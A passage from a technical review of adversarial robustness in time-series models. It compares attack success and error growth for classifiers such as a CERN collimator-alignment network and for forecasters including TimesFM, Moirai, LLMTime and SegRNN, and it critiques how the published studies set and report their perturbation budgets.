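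The earlier *Adversarial Attacks on Multivariate Time Series* (2020) compares a fully convolutional network with a nearest-neighbour classifier, which labels a series by finding the most similar training example under DTW. It reports that black-box attacks needed smaller perturbations to fool the convolutional network.

Restricting an attacker to queries does not necessarily make the classifier safe. *TSFool* (2022) compares attacks on recurrent classifiers, averaged over ten UCR datasets:

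| Attack | Access | Success rate | Relative perturbation size | Time per series |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Auto-Attack | White-box | 80.1% | 22.55% | 0.18 seconds |
| Boundary Attack | Queries only | 79.0% | 3.04% | 9.04 seconds |
| Transfer attack | None to the target | 19.5% | 7.68% | Not reported |

Boundary Attack matched Auto-Attack's success with perturbations about a seventh of the size, though it took 50 times as long. The smaller perturbations come from its search method, not from its having less knowledge of the model. Boundary Attack starts with a series that the model already misclassifies and gradually brings it closer to the original, whereas Auto-Attack works within a fixed budget and doesn't try to minimize the perturbation. The perturbation size reported for a fixed-budget attack can therefore be far above the minimum needed. The transfer attack did much worse than the one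 from ResNet to the FCN, which is further evidence that transfer depends on how similar the two models are.

### A classifier at the Large Hadron Collider

The budgets above are mostly conventions. *Adversarial Robustness of Time-Series Classification for Crystal Collimator Alignment* instead bases its budgets on errors that could plausibly occur in the signal. Its classifier helps operators at CERN, the European particle-physics laboratory, align crystals that steer stray particles away from the collider's beam and into an absorber. As a crystal rotates, two sensors record particle losses. The classifier, a convolutional network, labels each window of readings as showing good alignment ("channeling"), a weaker effect called a partial well, or neither.

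*Adversarial Robustness of Time-Series Classification for Crystal Collimator Alignment* models the two main sources of sensor error separately. The perturbation has a shared part for fluctuations in the beam, which affect both sensors together, and an independent part for electronic noise, which affects each sensor separately. The researchers used the noise in normal recordings to set limits of 0.10 standard deviations of the window for the shared part and 0.02 for the independent part, as a cautious upper bound on plausible errors. They also tested half and double those limits with PGD on 296 windows. Clean accuracy was 93.9%.

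| Shared limit | Independent limit | Largest total change per reading | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.01 | 0.06 | 87.2% |
| 0.10 | 0.02 | 0.12 | 79.4% |
| 0.20 | 0.04 | 0.24 | 39.2% |

Doubling the smallest perturbation budget lowered worst-case accuracy by 8 points, and doubling it again lowered it by another 40. The plausible budget lies just before the steepest measured part of the curve, so the conclusion depends on the noise estimate. If real errors can be twice as large as the researchers assumed, worst-case accuracy is 39% instead of 79%. The paper's formula also counts a window as robust when its predicted label doesn't change, even if that label is wrong, so strict robust accuracy could be up to 6 points lower.

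The measured accuracy also depended on the software. At the middle budget, accuracy under PGD was 79.4% in one library and 83.8% in another. The discrepancy was much larger when the researchers attacked the network's processed input directly. The system normalises each window and pads the start of short ones with zeros, and this attack could alter the padding, which no sensor error can do. Robust accuracy appeared to fall to 9.5%, but it was 76.7% after the attacked inputs were converted back into sensor signals.

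Operators watch how the predicted probabilities change as the window moves forward one reading at a time, so an isolated error might not mislead them. The researchers therefore looked for one perturbation of the recording that would affect 16 successive windows, numbered 190 to 205. Each reading had to keep the same altered value in every window that contained it. Within the plausible budget, they found one that smoothly changed the prediction from channeling to partial well throughout that stretch.

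An operator could then miss the correct alignment and have to repeat the scan. The demonstration used only one recording, so it doesn't show how often this is possible. Ordinary noise would also rarely take such a harmful form. But neighbouring windows share almost all their readings, so their agreement is weak evidence that a prediction is right.

### The shapes of the curve

The collimator classifier loses accuracy slowly at first and then much faster. This suggests that many windows have similar minimum perturbations. In that case, a test at a small budget gives little warning of the accuracy loss at twice that budget.

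On datasets such as TwoLeadECG, classifiers lose nearly all their accuracy by ε = 0.1. Only tests at smaller perturbation budgets would show whether the loss is gradual or sudden. A budget of 0.1 is too large for comparing classifiers on these datasets, but too small for comparing them on ItalyPowerDemand.

Other curves flatten before accuracy reaches zero. At a budget of about 0.25, Gu and colleagues' attack on InceptionTime succeeded on 75% to 90% of series, depending on the dataset, and larger budgets helped little. The remaining series may lie far from any decision boundary, or the attack may fail to find perturbations that would change their labels. The budget is also hard to compare with those in other papers, because Gu and colleagues describe 0.25 as a limit on the L2 norm but report perturbations with average L2 lengths of about 5 to 24.

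A curve that falls and then recovers, like the one for FGSM on FordA, reflects a failing attack and not a robust classifier.

Averaging over datasets produces a smoother curve than most individual classifiers have. If accuracy collapsed on every dataset, but at a different perturbation budget on each, the average would still decline gradually. An average of 27.3% at ε = 0.1 is therefore a poor guide to a particular classifier's accuracy. In the 2019 benchmark, accuracy under BIM was between 20% and 35% on only 13 of the 85 datasets.

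## How quickly do forecasting models lose accuracy as perturbations grow?

Forecasting error usually rises steadily with the perturbation budget, but it rises far faster for some models than for others. In one comparison of pretrained forecasters, the same attack at the same budgets multiplied one model's error by about 34 on average and another's by about 1.5.

### Household electricity and hard disks

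Researchers first attacked forecasters built for a single dataset or task. In 2020, for example, Dang-Nhu, Singh and colleagues attacked probabilistic autoregressive forecasters, which predict a range of possible values for each step. In 2022, Yoon, Park and colleagues studied how to make probabilistic forecasts robust.

In *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Multivariate Time-Series Forecasting*, Krishan, Mohapatra and Sengupta (2024) report error at several perturbation budgets, showing how it changes as the budget grows. They trained one LSTM to predict a household's daily electricity use and another to predict how many days a hard disk had left before failure, then attacked both with FGSM and BIM.

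Krishan and colleagues scaled the electricity data to run from 0 to 1 and the disk data to run from 0 to 255, so a perturbation budget (ε) of 0.2 is a fifth of the electricity range but less than a thousandth of the disk range. Budgets of 0.05 to 0.25 raised the error several-fold on the electricity data, while budgets of 0.05 to 0.2 raised it by less than 5% on the disk data. They concluded that the disk model was inherently robust to small perturbations and increased ε to as much as 11, but the difference in scaling could also explain the small rise in error. The table shows the rise in RMSE under BIM.

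| Electricity: ε | Share of range | Rise in error | Disks: ε | Share of range | Rise in error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 5% | 68% | 3 | 1.2% | 88% |
| 0.10 | 10% | 166% | 5 | 2.0% | 166% |
| 0.15 | 15% | 275% | 7 | 2.7% | 250% |
| 0.20 | 20% | 394% | 9 | 3.5% | 330% |
| 0.25 | 25% | 499% | 11 | 4.3% | 405% |

Perturbations of up to 4.3% of the data range raised the disk model's error by 405%. Perturbations limited to a slightly larger percentage of the range raised the electricity model's error by only 68%, so the supposedly robust disk model was more fragile by this measure.

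The disk curve is also nearly straight. Between ε = 3 and ε = 11, each increase of 2 in ε raised the RMSE by 0.053 to 0.060. At that rate, ε = 0.2 would add about 0.006 to the clean error of 0.0715, or 8%. The actual rise was 4.7%, so there is little sign of a threshold below which attacks fail.

Expressing perturbations as a share of the range is still imperfect, because a single extreme reading can set the range for a whole channel. The raw disk readings run from 0 to 10¹⁴, so a change of 4% of the range could be many times the channel's normal variation. Standard deviations would allow a fairer comparison. Krishan and colleagues also describe the changes as almost imperceptible, which is hard to accept when every value can move by a quarter of the full range.

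### Six pretrained forecasters

Zhang and colleagues attacked six time-series foundation models (pretrained forecasters) on eight datasets, including road traffic, solar power, retail sales and births. Each model read 128 past values. The attacks used the 16 budgets described earlier, in which ε and the share of steps changed each range from 0.25 to 1.

The white-box attack was PGD with 300 steps. The main query-only attack was SimBA, which picks a pattern at random, adds a little of it to the input, and keeps the change if the forecast gets worse. Otherwise, it tries subtracting the pattern. The table shows RED, the increase in error relative to the clean error, averaged over the 16 budgets.

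| Forecaster | PGD, average | PGD, range over datasets | SimBA, average | SimBA, range over datasets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TimesFM | 33.1 | 14.59 to 48.79 | 2.24 | 0.96 to 3.99 |
| Moirai | 0.92 | 0.31 to 1.63 | 0.40 | 0.06 to 0.72 |
| UniTS | 0.47 | 0.06 to 1.46 | 0.07 | −0.01 to 0.23 |
| TimeMoE | 0.31 | 0.04 to 0.81 | 0.77 | 0.37 to 1.60 |
| TabPFN-TS | Not tested | | 1.35 | 0.52 to 2.50 |
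| Chronos | Not tested | | 0.43 | 0.05 to 1.11 |

On the solar data, PGD raised TimesFM's error to about 50 times its clean value. Small clean errors can inflate such ratios, but they don't explain the gap between models, because the four models that PGD could attack on the electricity dataset all had clean errors of 27% or 28% of the series' average level. Under PGD, TimesFM's error rose to about 760% of that average, while the other three models' errors stayed below 40%.

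It is unclear how Zhang and colleagues scaled ε. This matters less here than for comparisons between datasets, because every model faced the same budgets on each dataset. But it makes it hard to judge whether the attacks were "subtle perturbations", as they describe them. If ε is in standard deviations, the largest budget lets an attack shift every reading by a full standard deviation.

Excluding TimesFM, RED varies more with the dataset than with the model. With the more damaging attack in each case, the average RED is 0.92 for Moirai, 0.77 for TimeMoE and 0.47 for UniTS, so the highest average is about twice the lowest. For UniTS alone, RED varies by a factor of 24 between datasets. The ranking of datasets by RED also differs between models. US births has the lowest RED for UniTS and the highest for TimeMoE, so a test on one dataset could easily rank these models in the wrong order.

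Zhang and colleagues suggest that more accurate forecasters are often more vulnerable, but the six models tested don't show a consistent trade-off, and six are too few to establish one. TimesFM fits the suggested pattern, since it had the lowest or nearly the lowest clean error on most datasets. But UniTS was almost as accurate and much harder to attack, and TabPFN-TS had the second-highest degradation under SimBA despite having the highest clean error on seven of the eight datasets.

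Some of the models also predict a range of possible values, so Zhang and colleagues repeated the comparison with the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS), which measures how well the whole predicted distribution matches the outcome. For Moirai, Chronos and TabPFN-TS, which are built to predict distributions, the average degradation changed by less than 5%. The attacks apparently damage the predicted distribution about as much as its central value.

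### The shape of the budget curve

In the untargeted attacks, the damage grew with ε and with the share of time steps changed, most clearly under PGD. Zhang and colleagues also plotted the error against ε for each dataset under SimBA. They describe Moirai as stable on US births but badly affected on the cloud-computing dataset, although its average RED under SimBA is 0.39 on both. The curves look different because they show absolute error, and Moirai's error without an attack was 0.03 times the average level on births and 1.19 times on cloud computing. A 39% increase is therefore barely visible on the births curve but large on the cloud-computing one.

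More recently, Su and colleagues attacked SegRNN, a recurrent forecaster, on electricity transformer data. They let each value change by 5%, 10%, 15% or 20%, and the error rose with this budget under every attack they tried. The gap between their own attack and PGD also widened. A weak attack can therefore give roughly the right error at a small budget but greatly underestimate it at a large one, which makes the error curve look flatter than it is.

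### Steering a forecast to a target

Zhang and colleagues found that in targeted attacks, increasing the perturbation budget eventually stops helping the attacker. Some levelling off is expected even for a linear model, because the attack cannot improve once the forecast reaches the target.

Each target was a transformation of the model's own clean forecast. The table shows how much of the distance to the target each attack closed, on average, for three of these transformations. A negative number means the forecast ended further from the target than it began.

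| Forecaster | Flipped sign: PGD | SimBA | Halved: PGD | SimBA | Upward drift: PGD | SimBA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TimesFM | 58% | 42% | 70% | 61% | 80% | 59% |
| Moirai | 48% | 18% | 60% | 16% | 64% | 25% |
| TimeMoE | 23% | 42% | −13% | 60% | 12% | 46% |
| UniTS | 45% | 14% | −76% | −40% | 9% | 4% |
| TabPFN-TS | | 37% | | 69% | | 49% |
| Chronos | | 6% | | −14% | | 6% |

Targets that change only part of the forecast were harder to reach. When the target changed only the last quarter of the horizon, PGD closed 29% of the distance to it for TimesFM and 1% for Moirai, and moved the forecasts of TimeMoE and UniTS further from it. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the models smooth their forecasts over time, which makes it difficult to move one part without the rest.

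The success measure probably adds to the difference, because it heavily penalizes changes outside the targeted segment. Suppose an attack raises a whole forecast by 2. If the target is 4 higher everywhere, the attack closes half the distance and scores 50%. But if the target is 4 higher only in the last quarter and unchanged elsewhere, the same attack increases the average distance from 1 to 2 and scores −100%.

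### Which low scores might be misleading?

TimeMoE's low scores under PGD probably reflect hidden gradients, and the targeted results support this explanation. SimBA moved TimeMoE's forecasts 60% of the way to the halved target without access to the model's parameters, while PGD, with full access, moved them further from the target.

The robustness of UniTS is harder to judge. PGD did more damage than SimBA on every dataset, as a white-box attack should, and Zhang and colleagues credit the model's resistance to its pretraining on several tasks at once. However, the results of targeted attacks are inconsistent. An attack aimed at flipping the forecast's sign moved it 45% of the way to that target, which would take a forecast of 10 to about 1, past the halved target of 5. Yet when PGD aimed directly at the halved target, the forecast ended up further from it than it started. These results are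 averages over many forecasts, so they aren't conclusive for any single one, but they suggest that PGD was failing to find effective perturbations and that UniTS is less robust than it looks.

Zhang and colleagues tested Chronos and TabPFN-TS only with query-based attacks. On TimesFM, PGD did about 15 times as much damage as SimBA, so a model that SimBA damages only slightly could still suffer much greater damage in the worst case. The other query-based method, ZOO, estimates gradients by changing one input value at a time. It was the weakest attack overall, but it was limited to 500 queries. For a 128-step input, that allows at most about four full gradient estimates, whereas PGD used 300 exact gradients.

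### Another test of TimesFM

Ma, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Keep the Lights On, Keep the Lengths in Check*, found much smaller accuracy losses for TimesFM. They attacked a later version, with 500 million parameters instead of 200 million, on hourly electricity use in northern Illinois. They used a perturbation scale of 0.2 for all the attacks but don't define its units.

| Attack | MAE | MSE | Variation explained (R²) |
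|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.257 | 0.182 | 77.4% |
| Query-only | 0.425 | 0.330 | 59.0% |
| FGSM | 0.534 | 0.454 | 43.5% |
| BIM | 0.651 | 0.628 | 21.8% |
| PGD | 0.665 | 0.673 | 16.1% |

PGD made the MAE 2.6 times as large, far less than the 28-fold rise that Zhang and colleagues found for the smaller version on their electricity dataset. One reason is that Ma and colleagues pushed every forecast towards zero instead of trying to maximise the error. They had evidently rescaled the data, because the published errors are far too small to be in megawatts, and zero was probably close to the series' mean. Always predicting the mean gives an R² of zero, which corresponds to an MSE of about 0.80 here. PGD had already covered about four-fifths of the gap between the clean MSE and that ceiling, so a larger perturbation budget couldn't have added much.

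Under the query-only attack, changing only 40% of the time steps gave an MAE of 0.403, close to the 0.425 from changing all of them. The sparse attack changed each chosen step by a larger amount, so the similar errors don't show that the other 60% hardly matter.

### Position, context length and model size

The steps just before the forecast are the most vulnerable. Zhang and colleagues established this by computing the gradient at each of the 128 input steps and recording the 25 largest. Moirai also had sensitive points at fixed positions in the window regardless of the dataset, perhaps because it reads the series in blocks. An attacker can also use other clues to choose when to attack. In *INTARG*, for instance, Tokgoz and colleagues pick the moments when the forecaster is most confident.

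Longer lookback windows made clean forecasts more accurate but attacks more harmful. In one test with ε = 0.5, the attacker could change half of the values in the window. Lengthening the window from 128 to 512 values, which let the attacker change 256 values instead of 64, increased the error under PGD more than sevenfold. If sensitivity grew with the square root of the number of inputs, as it does in some networks, the error would only double. The larger increase suggests that these models rely heavily on the additional history.

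Su and colleagues found the opposite for SegRNN, which became harder to attack as its window grew. They suggest that a longer history makes the forecast more stable. Their attack must also change a reading the same way in every window that contains it, and each reading appears in more windows when the windows are longer. The two studies differ in model, data and type of budget, so neither result is likely to hold for forecasters in general.

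In most cases, RED was higher for short forecast horizons than for long ones. Zhang and colleagues point out that long forecasts have larger clean errors, which lowers the ratio even if the attack adds just as much error. Moirai, however, degraded much more at the longest horizon.

Larger models tended to lose more accuracy under PGD, perhaps because they give an attack more directions to exploit. The evidence is limited to four model families with two or three sizes each, and in TimesFM the 200-million-parameter version was more vulnerable than the 500-million one. Zhang and colleagues think the larger version only appears more robust because its clean forecasts were worse. Under SimBA, they found no consistent effect of size. Model size may therefore affect how well gradient attacks work more than how sensitive a forecaster is to perturbations.

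### Forecasters built on large language models

Some forecasters use a large language model (LLM) trained on text. LLMTime writes the series as digits and has the LLM continue the sequence. Time-LLM converts the series into inputs for a frozen LLM and needs some training on the new data. Liu and colleagues attacked both, along with TimeGPT, a commercial forecaster that they class as an LLM although its developer trained it on time series from the start. For comparison, they included two conventional networks, iTransformer and TimesNet.

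Each model predicted 48 steps from the previous 96 on five datasets. The table shows the average rise in MAE under random noise and under attack, both at 2% of the dataset's mean. These averages are based on the errors that Liu and colleagues published.

| Forecaster | Random noise | Attack | Attack, range over datasets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time-LLM with GPT-2 | 7% | 33% | 22% to 53% |
| LLMTime with GPT-4 | 11% | 30% | 15% to 56% |
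| LLMTime with GPT-3.5 | 6% | 26% | 10% to 53% |
| TimeGPT | 3% | 25% | 1% to 65% |
| LLMTime with Mistral | 8% | 13% | 8% to 25% |
| LLMTime with Llama 2 | 6% | 12% | 3% to 28% |
| iTransformer | 6% | 10% | 4% to 23% |
| TimesNet | 1% | 4% | 2% to 7% |

Liu and colleagues conclude that LLM-based forecasters are generally less robust than conventional ones. That holds for the top four rows, but Mistral and Llama 2 did only slightly worse than iTransformer. The conventional networks also had an advantage because they were trained on each dataset's full training data, while LLMTime and TimeGPT were not trained on any of it.

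The attack reduced accuracy more than random noise did in 37 of the 40 combinations of model and dataset, but often only slightly, because the attack is itself close to random. The attacker adds a small random signal to the input and observes whether the forecast moves closer to a noise-like target. The published formula then divides this single change in the loss by the random signal's value at each time step, so the result either keeps the sign of the random signal at every step or reverses it at every step. The attacker is therefore choosing the better of a random pattern and its opposite.

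On average, this method does more damage than noise but much less than a gradient attack. The percentages in the table therefore show the damage from a low-effort attack, and a determined attacker could probably do much more.

The effect also depended on the data. On exchange rates, error rose by an average of 29% across the eight models under attack and 12% under noise. On hourly transformer data, it rose by 10% to 11% under attack and 3% under noise. Exchange rates often change little over 96 days, so a perturbation of 2% of the mean can be large compared with their normal movement, and even random changes of that size increase error.

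When Liu and colleagues increased the perturbation budget on three of the datasets, the attack outperformed noise by a wider margin. They chose 2% as a compromise between raising error and avoiding detection. Ma and colleagues later used the same method at their scale of 0.2 and raised TimeGPT's MAE by 28% on transformer data, 59% on the Illinois data and 175% on Romanian electricity use.

### Noise and structural faults

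Random noise gives a baseline for the damage from deliberate perturbations. *EIDOS* (2026) introduces a forecaster of the same name and compares it with Chronos-2 and Moirai2 under noise of up to 0.8 standard deviations. At that level, errors rose by more than 50% for Chronos-2 and Moirai2 and by about 31% for EIDOS. Sudden spikes more than doubled the errors of Chronos-2 and Moirai2. The PGD attack raised the error of the original Moirai by an average of 92%, with budgets that were mostly smaller than the noise if ε is in standard deviations.

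Real faults rarely look like noise or a gradient attack. In *TS-Fault*, Zhao, Xu and colleagues (2026) simulated four kinds of fault at five levels of severity and tested 21 forecasters on six datasets. In the two short disturbances, either a brief spike or shift appears at a slightly wrong time, or series that normally move together stop doing so. In the two larger ones, either the input's trend, cycle and volatility change while blocks of readings go missing, or a faulty sensor's error spreads to other channels. Zhao and colleagues placed the faults in parts of the window that matter most for forecasting, but didn't optimise them against each model.

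The short disturbances raised the median error by at most 18% for every model. The two larger kinds of fault raised it by thousands of percent for most models and accounted for all 884 cases in which the error grew at least tenfold. The table shows five of the forecasters, with MSEs averaged over all faults and severities. The ratio is the error with faults divided by the clean error, calculated for each dataset and then averaged.

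| Forecaster | Clean MSE | MSE with faults | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| TimesFM | 0.516 | 162.7 | 555 |
| Chronos | 0.613 | 165.6 | 513 |
| Moirai | 0.682 | 153.1 | 366 |
| Repeat the last value | 1.238 | 129.5 | 106 |
| LSTM | 0.733 | 0.780 | 1.07 |

The three foundation models had low errors on clean data, with TimesFM ranking second of the 21 models, but they had the three worst ratios. Zhao and colleagues suggest that pretraining gives these models strong priors about how series behave, and that the models fail when a fault breaks the pattern.

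The simplest forecaster in the table repeats the last reading, so its error can grow only if the fault changes that reading. Its MSE rose by 128, which in standardised units implies a typical shift of about 11 standard deviations. Even at the mildest severity, the same calculation gives a shift of more than three. The foundation models' errors grew by 19% to 29% more than this forecaster's did, so the gap is much smaller than it appears from the ratios. Most of their added error comes from following a badly corrupted input, which would affect any forecaster that relies on recent values.

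The LSTM's forecasts hardly changed, probably because its internal state stays within fixed limits however extreme the input is. By contrast, a model that normalises each window carries the window's corrupted level and spread directly into the forecast.

The test also treats every fault as an error in the data. When a fault changes the trend in the input, the test still scores the forecast against future values that follow the original trend. A model that picks up the new trend gets a large error, although its forecast might have been right if the change had been real.

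Robustness to faults is a poor predictor of robustness under attack. Chronos had one of the worst ratios in *TS-Fault* but lost comparatively little accuracy under SimBA, and Moirai's error less than doubled on average under PGD. Only TimesFM did very badly in both the fault and attack tests.

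## How much damage remains when the perturbation must be realistic?

Many laboratory attacks give the same past reading several different perturbed values, which could not happen in most live data streams. Su and colleagues tested how much this matters by attacking TimesNet, a convolutional forecaster, on road traffic data. When each value could change by up to 10%, FGSM raised the squared error by 85.9% if a reading could have several perturbed values and by 3.8% if it could have only one. An attack they designed for the one-value restriction raised the error by 15.5%.

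### Why overlapping windows conflict

A deployed forecaster makes a new forecast whenever a reading arrives, and each lookback window shares all but one of its readings with the previous window. With a 96-step window, a single reading appears in up to 96 windows. Standard attacks such as PGD optimize the perturbation for each window separately.

The autoregressive model described earlier shows how this leads to a contradiction. It predicts the next value as 1.6 times the latest value minus 0.8 times the one before. Suppose an attacker with a budget of 0.1 wants every forecast to be too high.

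| Forecast | Change to reading 2 | Change to reading 3 | Change to reading 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step 4, from readings 2 and 3 | −0.1 | +0.1 | |
| Step 5, from readings 3 and 4 | | −0.1 | +0.1 |

Each pair of changes raises its forecast by 0.24, but reading 3 would have to be 0.1 too high for the first forecast and 0.1 too low for the second. An attacker could do this by altering the model's copy of the data before every forecast, but not by tampering with a sensor.

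If each reading can have only one perturbation, the attacker has two good options in this model. Raising every reading by 0.1 raises every forecast by 0.08. Alternating between +0.1 and −0.1 shifts each forecast by the full 0.24, but the direction of the shift also alternates. The table shows the highest long-run squared error the attacker can cause, as a multiple of the clean value, if every clean forecast is 0.1 too high.

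| ε | Each window attacked separately | One perturbation per reading | Share of the added error that remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1.54 | 1.17 | 31% |
| 0.05 | 4.8 | 2.4 | 38% |
| 0.1 | 11.6 | 6.8 | 55% |
| 0.5 | 169 | 145 | 86% |

Requiring an attack to be consistent reduces the damage most at small budgets, where most of the added squared error comes from pushing each forecast further in the direction it is already wrong. A consistent attack can't do that fully for every forecast.

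### One perturbation per reading

Su and colleagues attacked four forecasters with different designs: FreTS, SegRNN, TimesNet and iTransformer. Each predicted 96 steps from the previous 96, using data on electricity transformers (ETT), electricity use and road traffic. To make existing attacks consistent across overlapping windows, they attacked each window separately and then randomly picked one of the conflicting perturbations for each reading. Their own attack adds up the loss gradients from all the windows that contain a reading and moves the reading in the direction of the total. The table shows the rise in MSE, averaged over the four forecasters unless stated otherwise. In the transfer column, each attack used one forecaster as a substitute for the other three.

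| Dataset | Adapted PGD | Adapted BIM | Su and colleagues' attack | Range over forecasters | Su and colleagues' attack, transfer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ETT | 4.6% | 6.3% | 10.9% | 8.1% to 13.8% | 6.5% |
| Electricity | 5.4% | 7.5% | 25.7% | 14.8% to 55.6% | 8.0% |
| Traffic | 1.9% | 3.1% | 9.5% | 4.0% to 15.5% | 2.1% |

PGD did less damage than BIM here, although it is usually at least as strong. The step size probably explains this, which makes BIM the fairer baseline. Both attacks took ten steps, each a tenth of the budget. That is just enough for BIM, which starts at the clean value, to reach the edge of the budget, but PGD starts at a random point and often falls short. If the gradient always points the same way, PGD ends three-quarters of the way to the edge on average. This is close to the results on ETT and electricity, where PGD added 73% and 72% as much error as BIM.

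The largest increase, 55.6%, was for iTransformer on the electricity data, but its MSE under attack (0.240) was still lower than TimesNet's on clean data (0.259).

On the traffic data, five of the eight adapted attacks made SegRNN's forecasts more accurate, lowering the MSE by 0.7% to 3.8%. The biggest improvement came from an attack based on Bayesian optimisation, which lowered SegRNN's MSE by 3.8% whichever of the four models it targeted. Its perturbations therefore seem to have acted as noise, and a little noise happened to help SegRNN, which had the highest clean error of the four on this dataset. Su and colleagues' attack raised SegRNN's error by 4% relative to the clean error and by 8% relative to the error under that noise.

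On ETT, SegRNN's error rose as the budget grew from 5% to 20% of each value. One step of the researchers' own attack did nearly as much damage there as 15 steps, which suggests the loss is close to linear for perturbations of this size.

They then lifted the consistency rule for the other attacks on TimesNet, using the traffic data.

| Attack | Rise in MSE, each window separately | Rise in MSE, one perturbation per reading |
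|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 85.9% | 3.8% |
| PGD | 59.6% | 2.8% |
| ADJM, which pushes forecasts up or down | 105.3% | 1.2% |
| Su and colleagues' attack | Not applicable | 15.5% |

Attacking windows separately lost its advantage when the perturbations were applied to other models. FGSM perturbations made this way for TimesNet raised the average error of the other three forecasters by 0.2%, compared with 0.9% for the consistent attack.

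These figures may understate the worst case, as with any attack. The printed formula may also contain a mistake. It multiplies each step by the reading instead of the reading's absolute value, which would push negative standardised readings the wrong way. If the code does the same, a corrected attack would cause larger errors.

However, nobody could carry out the attack live, because it uses the true future values and each perturbation is chosen partly for its effect on windows that have not yet occurred.

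### When only the newest reading can change

*Real-Time Adversarial Attacks* (2019) describes the limits on an attacker who works with data as it arrives. At time t, the attacker has seen only the values x₁ to xₜ. If processing takes d steps, the first value they can still change is the one at time t + d + 1, so they must choose each perturbation before seeing the value it will alter.

Joe, Shin and Hamm (2022), in *Online Evasion Attacks on Recurrent Models*, measured how much not knowing future inputs weakens an attack. They attacked recurrent networks on six datasets, including hospital records, a building's energy use and images from a car. A recurrent network reads each value once, so overlapping windows are not a problem. The attacker could change only the current input, and used a second network to predict later inputs.

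At the largest budgets tested, this attack was on average 98% as successful at steering the output as one that knew the true future. An attack that ignored the future was only about 70% as successful. Replacing the attack's predictions of the future with randomly chosen past data gave about 91%, so the attacker gained more from accounting for the network's memory than from predicting accurately. The 98% may make the attack look better than it is, because two attacks that both succeed almost every time can differ only slightly. Speed can also limit the attack. On the driving images, it needed 0.25 seconds per step, while a camera usually delivers a new image every 0.03 seconds.

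*On the Effects of Online Black-Box Attacks against Mobile Network Capacity Forecasters* (Miermont, Fiandrino and Suarez-Tangil, 2026) studies attacks on models that use the last six readings to forecast how much capacity a mobile network cell will need next. The attacker can query the model but not see inside it, and cannot see future readings or change past ones. They can raise or lower the newest reading by a fixed amount or leave it alone, and that reading is then part of the input to the next six forecasts.

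The study measures damage with an operator's cost function instead of MAE or MSE. Any shortfall in capacity has a cost of about 1, however small it is. Excess capacity has a cost proportional to the excess, beyond a small margin. Perturbations of 10% of peak traffic raised the average cost on data from Milan from 0.13 to 0.31, or 2.38 times its clean value. If the attacker had known the true future, the cost would have been 3.1 times its clean value. On a second dataset, the cost rose only from 0.13 to 0.23.

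Most of the difference between the datasets comes from the cost function. The attack changed the forecasts by similar amounts, 21% on average in Milan and 17% in the second dataset. But more of the Milan forecasts were only just above demand, so a similar shift pushed more of them below it. The share of forecasts with too little capacity rose from 2.9% to 10.5% in Milan and from 2.3% to 4.4% in the second dataset. A 2.38-fold increase in cost is therefore not comparable with a 2.38-fold increase in MAE.

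The damage was greatest in the first forecast after the last perturbed reading, and faded as the perturbed readings left the window. Miermont and colleagues simulated the attacker's estimate of future traffic by adding unbiased noise to the true values. A real attacker's estimate could be biased, which would probably weaken the attack.

### Attacking only some of the time

Tokgoz and colleagues restrict the attack to fewer than 10% of time steps, which the attacker selects as the data arrive. Their forecaster predicts home electricity use one step ahead from minute-by-minute data scaled to between 0 and 1. The table shows the RMSE on the attacked steps under FGSM for 25 homes in Texas.

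| ε | Selected moments | Attack without selection |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.230 | 0.098 |
| 0.10 | 0.245 | 0.130 |
| 0.15 | 0.257 | 0.161 |

The study's headline factor of 2.42 is the ratio of the errors under these two kinds of attack in the most favourable case. It is not an increase over the clean error, which the researchers don't report.

Much of the gap may come from the timing of the attacks rather than the perturbations. The attack occurs when the model's prediction interval, the range likely to contain the next value, is unusually wide. Tokgoz and colleagues describe these as moments of high confidence, but a wide interval normally means low confidence. Many of these moments came at peaks in demand, when forecasts could be worse even without an attack.

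The errors in the table support this explanation. They rise almost linearly with the budget, and extrapolating to a budget of zero gives an error of about 0.22 at the selected moments and 0.07 without selection. Tripling the budget also added less error at the selected moments (0.027) than without selection (0.063). Reporting the clean error at the selected moments would settle the question.

It is also unclear whether the attack alters only the newest reading each time or the whole recent window. Altering the whole window would require changing earlier readings after the fact.

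### An alarm instead of a norm

Anand and Pappas argue that the risk of detection limits real attackers more than any norm does. In their set-up, a detector calculates a score from the data and the forecasts, and raises an alarm if the score passes a threshold. The operator uses clean data to choose a threshold that gives a tolerable number of false alarms. An attack is within budget if it doesn't increase the alarm rate.

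A lower detection threshold leaves less room for an attack but causes more false alarms. The size of the perturbation it permits depends on the detector, the data and the forecaster. In some linear models with unstable dynamics, a perturbation can grow without limit while the detector's score stays low, so limiting alarms doesn't always limit the perturbation in any norm.

The table shows the results for a single electricity customer. The first detector measures how badly a small neural network, called an autoencoder, reconstructs the data. The second uses the size of the forecast error. For comparison, the last row has a conventional limit on the perturbation and no detector. Each forecaster had already undergone adversarial training, so an ordinary forecaster might do worse.

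| Limit on the attack | False alarms | Clean MAE | MAE under attack | L2 length of the perturbation | MAE per unit of length |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autoencoder | 4 to 5 a month | 46.4 | 224.9 | 634 | 0.35 |
| Forecast error | 2 to 3 a year | 46.2 | 107.9 | 236 | 0.46 |
| Conventional | None | 46.4 | 153.9 | 397 | 0.39 |

Anand and Pappas prefer the autoencoder because it gives the lowest error per unit of perturbation. But an operator is affected by the total error, which was twice as high with the autoencoder as with the other detector because the autoencoder let through much larger perturbations. It did so even though it raised far more false alarms.

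The second detector's threshold nearly determines the result. It limits the L2 norm of the error over the 12-hour forecast to 400, so the MAE can't exceed 400/√12, or about 115. The attack reached 107.9, so a stronger one could have added little without triggering the detector. However, an operator can calculate this error only after the 12 hours have passed, when the forecast may already have caused damage.

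The researchers also tested forecasters without adversarial training on three other datasets. With the autoencoder as detector, PGD multiplied the error by 5.7 on San Francisco traffic but raised it by only 14% on river flow and 0.3% on US births. The births figure is probably so low because PGD's search was weak. With the forecast-error detector, PGD again had almost no effect on the births data, but an attack that used no gradients and had no access to the model raised the error to 2.4 times its clean value.

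To find out what makes these forecasters fragile, Anand and Pappas analyse a simplified linear version under an L2 budget. Its forecasts are Hu, where u is the input and H is a matrix. A perturbation of length ε can shift the forecast by at most ε times the largest singular value of H, which is the greatest factor by which H can stretch an input. Their bounds on this factor depend on three properties of the model:

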